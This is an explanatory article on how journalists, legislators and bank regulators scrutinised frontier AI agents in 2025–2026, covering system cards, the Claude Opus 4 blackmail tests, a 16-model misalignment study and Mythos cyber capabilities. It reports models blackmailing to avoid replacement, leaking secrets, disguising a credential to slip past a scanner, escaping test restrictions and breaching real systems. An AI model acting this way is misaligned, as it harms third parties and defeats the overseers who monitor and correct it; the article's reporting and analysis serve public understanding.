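# Public scrutiny of autonomous AI agents after frontier model launches

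## Launches, autonomous agents and who scrutinises them

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text to produce new text. Until recently, most people knew such models as chatbots. The Associated Press recalled in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) that two years earlier the public knew artificial intelligence mainly for simple tasks such as looking things up and making pictures, whereas the newest models work through long, complicated problems by themselves. The companies that build the strongest models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When one of them releases a new model, journalists, legislators, regulators and prosecutors ask whether it is safe, who is responsible for what it does, and sometimes whether the company should have released it. Between July and September 2026, all four companies disclosed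 that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Frontier models and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model can lose that status without changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art across a broad set of tests. It uses capability rather than computing power or money spent, which are easier to measure, because the risks follow more directly from what a model can do. The term "general-purpose" excludes specialised systems, such as the software in a self-driving car, even if they are highly capable.

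"Agent" is a much looser word. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no accepted definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI emphasises that an agent completes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasises that the model itself directs the process and chooses the tools. The paper divides the concept into five measurable dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals and coherence over time. Researchers need that much detail to compare systems, but a narrower definition is enough to follow a public argument: an autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. The last condition matters most. A chatbot that runs one web search before answering has used a tool, but it isn't an autonomous agent because nobody has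 left it to carry out a task unsupervised.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents' autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can build a very capable model into a product that stops to ask permission, or into one that never does. If that is right, "the agent did it" is a poor answer to the question of who is responsible, because somebody chose how much the agent could do on its own.

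Autonomy also changes the risks. When a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, a person still has to carry them out, so safety work could concentrate on what the model says. An agent acts directly on a computer system, for example by deleting a file or sending a message. Many safety controls approve or block one action at a time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that this is not enough, because a long-running agent can take a series of acceptable-looking steps to an outcome that nobody would have approved. In one of OpenAI's examples, a scanner stopped a model from using an access credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, then continued. OpenAI's remedy was a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause it.

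That monitor is more often an AI system than a person. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies frontier models with the companies' cooperation. Painter said that agents can now finish tasks that would take human experts days. Painter also said that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI to monitor the agents.

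### Launch, internal deployment and system card

A company launches a model when it makes it available outside the company, either to everyone or to chosen customers. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic did both with one new model, releasing it under two names (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has some of those safeguards relaxed, went only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic had split the previous model in the same way, into Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

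Internal deployment here means a company's own use of a model, whether or not the model is ever launched. The usual definition is narrower and covers only systems that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that are on sale and also do sensitive work inside the company. They instead count any model that performs "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure. Under both their definition and the one used here, internal deployment can continue after a launch.

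The word "deploy" is ambiguous on its own. Brundage and colleagues use it for both internal and external use, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that most of the definitions it examined could cover more than a public or commercial release. So when a company writes that it tested a model "before deployment", its own staff may already have been using the model.

Outside attention mostly begins at launch. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), problems in a launched product become visible and companies often respond with improvements, while internal use gives outsiders no such signals. Regulation has begun to cover internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and that under a European code of practice, companies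 are asked how they use a model in their own development work. They add that neither specifies what a developer should disclose about those deployments.

A model can affect the outside world before any launch. OpenAI described such a case on 20 July 2026. It had assigned an unreleased model to a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting around the restrictions on its test environment and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another firm was evaluating on the same contest. The consequences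 were mild, even useful.

A system card is the document a company publishes with a model, reporting its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a report of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cybersecurity, behaviour as an agent and the model's welfare. Cards can include unflattering findings. In this one, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. But Anthropic also states that it ran most of the evaluations itself, and readers have little means of checking them. Brundage and colleagues found that cards often omit details of method and sometimes do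 not name the outside testers. California now requires a similar document. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), SB 53 obliges a developer to publish a "transparency report" on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model.

### The order of events in a launch

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows the usual sequence, though the early steps overlap. Internal use comes first and can last a long time; Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a test before internal use, an alignment evaluation that checks whether the model behaves as intended and can block that use. OpenAI had earlier announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models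 intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

In its safety testing, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities. By that judgement, the model can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing every step. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal coding work, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment both during development and after deployment.

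Companies bring in outside testers before releasing a model. Anthropic states that the testers' findings contribute to its decision whether to launch. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government institutes found before release and that the developers then fixed. They also report that only a select few evaluators get early or privileged access, and that most have no more access than an ordinary user.

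The announcement and the system card usually reach the public together. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra with a seven-point safety summary and a link to the full card. Press stories followed within a day. The Next Web (2026) reported that access would widen in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations, and that concern over the model's hacking ability had delayed its release earlier in the year. It also said that a claim about artificial general intelligence had taken most of the attention. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* focused instead on the fifth point in OpenAI's summary, that the model is better at staying within safety limits than its predecessor but harder to monitor.

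Official scrutiny can come soon after a launch but concern an earlier event. On 9 September, six days after a launch, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter with 16 detailed questions. Reuters reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* that Hawley was asking about a breach in July, when OpenAI agents under test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

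### The scrutineers

The people who examine these companies differ in what they can see and in what they can compel, and few have much of both.

Reporters can't compel companies to answer, but they uncover information, and their questions sometimes prompt companies to disclose more. After The Wall Street Journal inquired, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Officials also use what reporters publish. When House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in August, they cited a Reuters story about monitoring systems that had been off during earlier tests, as Reuters noted in *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

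Outside evaluators see more if the company lets them. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. METR also investigated the Hugging Face breach with Redwood Research, another research group, according to Sharma's *From chatbots to hackers* (2026). The work is harder without a company's help. Transluce, a research lab, found what looked like attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, but could not confidently link them to OpenAI. The underlying weakness, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. A White House accord may widen evaluators' role. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatory companies agreed to hire external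 auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors whom the companies choose and pay could also depend on their goodwill.

Legislators can write letters, hold hearings and pass laws. Twenty-nine House members signed the August letter to OpenAI, and 22 signed a similar one to Anthropic. The 30 September Senate hearing at which Painter testified ended without agreement on next steps. California's legislature has gone further, passing a law that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the first from any US state aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency.

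A New York statute will let the state's financial regulator write and enforce rules for frontier developers from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the lawyer Fiona Phillips argues that governments lack the developers' expertise and their knowledge of what happens inside the models.

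Prosecutors can demand evidence. The technology news site ITWeb reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models. Courts can order a company to stop what it is doing, but only once somebody sues. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking the court to halt AI development that the groups call "blatantly illegal", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*.

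### Timeline, May 2025 to November 2026

The Associated Press timeline gives most of the dates from July to September 2026, and *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, records the November launches.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4 |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview |
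| 12 June 2026 | The US Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents breached Hugging Face |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 24 September 2026 | Australia's prime minister reveals an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal |
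| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 12 November 2026 | Four advocacy groups sue five AI companies |
| November 2026 | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2; OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

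## Test results and real incidents

A test result is behaviour that was seen in an evaluation and affected nobody outside it. An incident is an event in which an AI system affected real people, systems or data in a way nobody had authorised. After an incident, somebody has to tell the victims, repair the damage and perhaps answer for it. A test result shows only how often a model did something in a particular situation with particular instructions, not whether it would do the same elsewhere.

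Readers who mistake a test result for a real incident believe in an event that never happened. When they learn that the victim was fictional, they may make the opposite mistake and dismiss the finding altogether.

The confusion is older than the current agents. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television. In Harari's version, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a person through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and pretended to have a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track. Harari had not embellished much: OpenAI's own system card left out the prompts too. (The worker was real, which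 makes this a slightly awkward example of a test result, but the researchers had arranged the contact themselves.)

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In one group of safety tests, its staff asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The model's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

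The card's best-known figure, an 84% blackmail rate, comes from a version of this scenario in which the emails state that the replacement shares the current model's values and is more capable. Blackmail was more frequent when the emails implied that the values differed. In both versions, the designers limited the model to blackmail or accepting its replacement because, given more options, it strongly preferred to plead with decision-makers by email.

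Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones. It added that they did not appear to reflect a tendency present in ordinary contexts. The 84% figure comes from runs of a single scenario, while "rare" describes how seldom the testers could produce such behaviour across everything they tried. Reporting only the percentage makes blackmail sound like a habit, but leaving it out hides that Anthropic had found a situation in which the model resorted to blackmail most of the time.

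The card also included a warning from Apollo Research, an outside testing group, against deploying an early version of the model, even internally. In most of its tests of that version, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic attributed the results largely to the model's excessive readiness to obey harmful instructions, a fault it later mitigated. But Anthropic had not repeated Apollo's tests on the final model, so it based its assurance that the problem had shrunk on other, similar scenarios.

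### How the press reported it

Most of the headlines did not mention a test. Readers had to read further in some articles than in others to learn that the scenario was fictional.

Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* had one of the most alarming openings, claiming that the model can blackmail developers and isn't afraid to do it. But the article was also one of the more accurate accounts. Its subheading called the affair "fabricated", its second paragraph mentioned the fictional company, and it gave the 84% figure with the correct condition. It did, however, attribute Apollo's finding to Claude Opus 4 without mentioning that Apollo had tested an early version.

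The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, also reads like a report of a real threat. The summary above the article mentions a "fictional test", the second paragraph sets out the scenario, and the third gives the choice between blackmail and going offline. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* mentions testing in its first sentence and uses the word "rare" in its fourth paragraph, but mentions the fictional company only in its ninth. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) first mentions "fictional emails" about halfway through. Its headline is easier to defend than the others, since the test did show an ability.

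The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* refers to tests and simulated threats but never explains that the engineer and the affair did not exist. A reader could finish it believing that an Anthropic employee had received a threat. Shibu's (2025) headline for the business magazine Entrepreneur, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, probably departed furthest from the card. It turned a result from one artificial scenario into a prediction about the reader's own use of the model, which is the inference that Anthropic had warned against. The subheading did, however, describe the choice that the model faced.

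Later accounts tended to drop the qualifications. Five weeks after the launch, AFP's *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025) reported that Claude 4 had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". Fortune's version (2025) ended its headline with "during stress-testing scenarios", but did not explain until the tenth paragraph that such behaviour appeared only when researchers deliberately provoked it. In July the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and that this had "already happened". He later told Quanta Magazine that his source was a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card. The magazine found a matching Apollo test, in which researchers had ordered the model to achieve its goal at all costs and explained how it might copy itself.

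### The follow-up on 16 models

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic misalignment*, a larger study that tested whether the blackmail was specific to Claude. It covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, Alex learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that afternoon is having an affair. In a second scenario, a supposed competitor asks Alex for confidential defence blueprints.

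The researchers varied two possible motives. One was a threat to replace the model. The other was a conflict between the company's new direction and a goal that the system prompt had given the model, usually to serve American interests. They ran each combination 100 times per model. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaked blueprints: goal conflict only |
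|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

With neither motive present, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak in the control runs was a single one by Llama 4 Maverick. Finding a secret was therefore not enough to make the models turn to blackmail. A survival instinct does not explain the results by itself either. The threat of replacement alone was enough to lead Claude Opus 4 to blackmail, but GPT-4.1 almost never blackmailed anyone under that threat alone. GPT-4.1 did leak the blueprints almost every time its assigned goal was at stake, even when its own future was secure.

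Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers added instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage.

These percentages do not rank the companies' models by safety. Anthropic's researchers developed the scenarios on two Claude models, revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, and did not look for scenarios that might specifically elicit it from other companies' models. Anthropic also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use, by its own models or anyone else's.

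### Whether contrived tests are news

Many people concluded that such results do not deserve headlines. They point out, and Anthropic concedes, that the researchers built the situation to produce the behaviour. The researchers implied, for instance, that the rest of the board was out of reach and that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind.

The next premise, that a model in such a set-up is continuing a story and has no aim of its own, is more contentious. Quanta Magazine likens chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever premise their partner offers. Anthropic also accepts part of this argument, noting that putting an affair and a shutdown together in a small set of emails may lead the model to use both, much as an audience expects a gun shown in a play to be fired.

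*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend, with research on ape language in the 1970s. Researchers then believed they had taught apes sign language, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in scheming research: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions and too much talk of what models want or believe. They also complain that the media often report this research in lurid terms. Anthropic's follow-up meets the demand for controls fairly well, but it often uses the mental vocabulary they object to.

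One experiment in the follow-up counts against the idea that the model was only playing along. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. If it had only been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often when it said it was being tested. But Anthropic acknowledges that a model's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produces its behaviour, so the result is suggestive at best.

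From these premises, the critics correctly infer that the percentages are almost no evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use. But to conclude that the results are not news, they must also assume that only frequency in ordinary use matters, which is the weakest part of their argument.

Developers run such tests to find failures, such as blackmail, before they harm anyone. Jan Leike, who heads Anthropic's safety work, told Axios that as models become more capable, they also gain the capabilities they would need to deceive. Car crash tests are contrived too, and they are accepted even though most drivers never hit a concrete block. The comparison is limited because a model, unlike a car, might behave differently when it is being tested.

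*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* addresses the complaint that a scenario which took hundreds of attempts to build bears little resemblance to real use. Another reply, *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations*, questions whether real use is so different. People already run models with strange prompts and faulty supporting software, and some of these setups look as odd as anything in a safety test. It also matters little whether a model "means" to cause harm. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is sceptical of talk about AI survival instincts, told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only role-playing.

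There is some evidence that the tests were useful. Researchers noted in a 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog that the company had since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail evaluations. This is only limited reassurance, because a developer can improve a model's behaviour on a known test without improving it elsewhere.

The finding was newsworthy, but reports of it also needed to describe the test conditions. Nolan did this in one sentence, calling the test "highly contrived" and then explaining what the model had proved capable of when it had a survival-like objective and no ethical option. This is harder to do in a title. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) refers to Anthropic's most artificial scenario, in which a model could cancel the emergency alert for an executive trapped in a server room. Most of the models in that test did so at least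 some of the time. Only the subheading explains that these were simulations.

### An evaluation that reached real systems

The distinction is harder to apply when a test affects real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which models were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. By the definitions used here, that was an incident, even though it happened during an evaluation, because it affected people who had no part in the evaluation and had not agreed to it.

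If the event were classified by what the model believed, its category might have changed between July and September, although nothing had changed for the owners of the 15 systems. Anthropic first described the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, after finding that the model behind the package had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), included both the setting and the effect.

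The episode also shows a limit of contrived tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a security exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and that could not be solved within the intended bounds.

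## Dangerous capability and the bank regulators

The blackmail tests measured what models tend to do in a particular situation. Developers also test what a model can do when instructed, including whether it has dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The results can alarm officials even if the model has never misbehaved. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to vetted organisations. The US Treasury Secretary called in the heads of the country's largest banks the same day because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

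### Capability, misuse and misalignment

A model's dangerous capabilities can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person uses them for a harmful purpose. For example, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that someone in China had likely used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks. In misalignment, the model itself pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Vetting customers reduces misuse but does much less about misalignment, because a model can also act in unintended ways when its user is honest.

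In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every measure, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger because they hire the expert for harder climbs. A lapse by a more capable model can likewise cause more damage. Early versions of the model had, on rare occasions, taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and a few times they seemed to hide what they had done.

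Anthropic restricted the model mainly because it feared misuse, which is hard to prevent in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need the same skills. The company monitors three kinds of request: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those that are sometimes innocent, such as developing an exploit (a working method of attack); and those that are usually innocent, such as looking for flaws. It chose not to block any of these for the vetted organisations, whose work might require all three.

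Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), states that the company did not explicitly train the model for these skills. It attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, other companies' models will acquire similar skills as they improve, and regulators had reason to worry about more than one product.

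### What Anthropic and outside testers found

Anthropic reported that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. That may be the most worrying result for misuse, because it means more people could mount a sophisticated attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned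 about the model's ability to build complete attacks from flaws as well as find them.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details, and critics could still accuse it of hype. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had made them. The count of serious flaws also relied heavily on the model's own ratings. Human reviewers had examined 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The system card shows that the Firefox testers had removed some of the browser's usual defences, and that nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed.

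The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

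But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given a way in, but the institute could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk. Another outside tester, whose results Anthropic included in the system card, found that the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

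In April the model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial system. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that about a month later a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the corporate one in six. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace.

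None of these tests measured the chance of a successful attack on a large bank. Anthropic looked for flaws in individual programs, and the institute used a network that nobody was guarding. A bank runs many of the same programs but also has security staff and monitoring to protect them. The results gave good reason to urge banks to fix their software faster, but much less reason to predict a banking crisis.

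### The regulators respond

The meeting on 7 April took place at the Treasury in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wanted to make sure banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions. CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* confirmed the meeting from its own sources. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, although JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had named as a partner in its release.

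None of Anthropic's published examples specifically concerned a financial institution, but banks depend on the same operating systems and suppliers as other companies, and on one another. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes economists at the International Monetary Fund, who warned that extreme losses from a cyberattack could strain banks' funding and raise doubts about their solvency.

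The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders on 10 April. On 29 April Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, told technology and risk chiefs across the industry in an email that models such as Mythos left much less time to deal with a threat. The public learned of the email in July, when Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request, according to CNA's *Canada regulator cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in warning to banks*. The regulator posted a public bulletin on AI only after Reuters sent it questions.

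In Britain the argument was more about access. The restrictions that kept the model from attackers had also kept it from most British banks. By mid-July only a very small number had it, mostly the British arms of American lenders, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called on the United States to cooperate more, arguing that no country could seal itself off from systems that cross borders. Harriet Rees, appointed by the finance ministry as an "AI champion" for the sector, wanted Britain to develop its own models and build relationships with suppliers in countries such as China and France. Rohit Dhawan, another of the champions, suggested designating AI companies as "critical" to finance, which would bring them under the financial regulators.

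The Star's *Wall Street watchdogs pause some cyber exams after Mythos shock* reported in May that the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest American banks. Its unnamed sources said that the banks needed time to strengthen their systems and that examiners were still in touch with them. Banks with access to Mythos had moved from early alarm to a long list of repairs, and Dimon said he thought JPMorgan had hundreds of people working on them full time. The pause made practical sense if the specialists making repairs would otherwise have been preparing for examiners, but it meant fewer formal checks when officials thought the danger was rising.

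Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), thought that supervision was already too weak. In a letter to Bessent on 3 June, she objected to a rule that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had proposed. The rule would let examiners act on a weakness only if material harm to a bank's finances was "likely", not merely possible. Warren argued that this is hard to establish for known flaws that nobody has yet exploited, the kind that Mythos Preview finds in large numbers. She also criticised the loss of almost a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks look for weaknesses. She asked Bessent eight questions, with answers due by 16 June. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that Warren later pressed the regulators to drop such limits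 on examiners altogether.

The Fed had warned banks about a model that it could not use itself. Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told a Senate hearing on 15 July that he was still seeking access to Mythos and other advanced models. CNBC, reporting on the testimony in *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), noted that Anthropic had added more than 150 organisations in June without including the Fed. At least one other bank regulator, the OCC, had been trying out the model in May. The Fed could begin improving its defences without Mythos by following the AI Security Institute's advice to organisations to install updates promptly, control access and keep good logs. But it could not use the model to search its own systems, as JPMorgan could, and it had to rely on others' accounts of the model it was warning banks about.

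In April the regulators had worried about attackers with a powerful model, and by October they were also worried about the banks' own AI agents. The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC wanted to know how banks limited these agents, whether people still made the key decisions and how a bank would shut an agent down, Khaleej Times reported.

### Who decided to hold the model back

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided against general release largely because of the model's cyber abilities. It added in a footnote that its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required this. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic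 offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, gave another account on Fox News three days later. Asked about the bank meeting, he said the government's precautions included Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release" until "our officials have figured everything out".

In both accounts, Anthropic agreed to the restriction, but they differ on who could end it. Anthropic tied wider release to better safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less dangerous model. In Hassett's account, the company was waiting for officials, though he mentioned no order or legal power. Anthropic and the government may have had an informal understanding, since the company acknowledged "ongoing discussions" with the government, and a source told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that it had briefed senior officials before the release.

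Later events fit Anthropic's account better. Within about a week the Treasury was asking Anthropic for access to the model, according to press reports that Warren cited, which would be an odd request if the government controlled the release. In late May Anthropic itself announced plans to offer models of this class to its customers within weeks. Most likely, Anthropic made the decision in April, and officials knew of it and approved. Hassett then presented it as part of the government's response.

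By July that description was no longer adequate. The Commerce Department's export-control order in June had forced Anthropic to withdraw the successor model, Mythos 5, and the government then allowed it back to selected "trusted partners" before lifting the controls. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access. Warsh told senators, "We are not the deciders as to who has access", and said he had been putting the Fed's case to authorities across the government. Anthropic had decided which banks to leave off the list in April, but banks still waiting in July had to deal with the government as well, and neither had published criteria that Warsh or the British banks could point to.

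### Private briefings

Neither the Treasury nor the Fed published an account of what Bessent and Powell had told the bank chiefs. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, by a master's student at Cornell Law School in the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticizes this informality, arguing that the warning may have changed the banks' legal position without leaving any record of what the banks were told.

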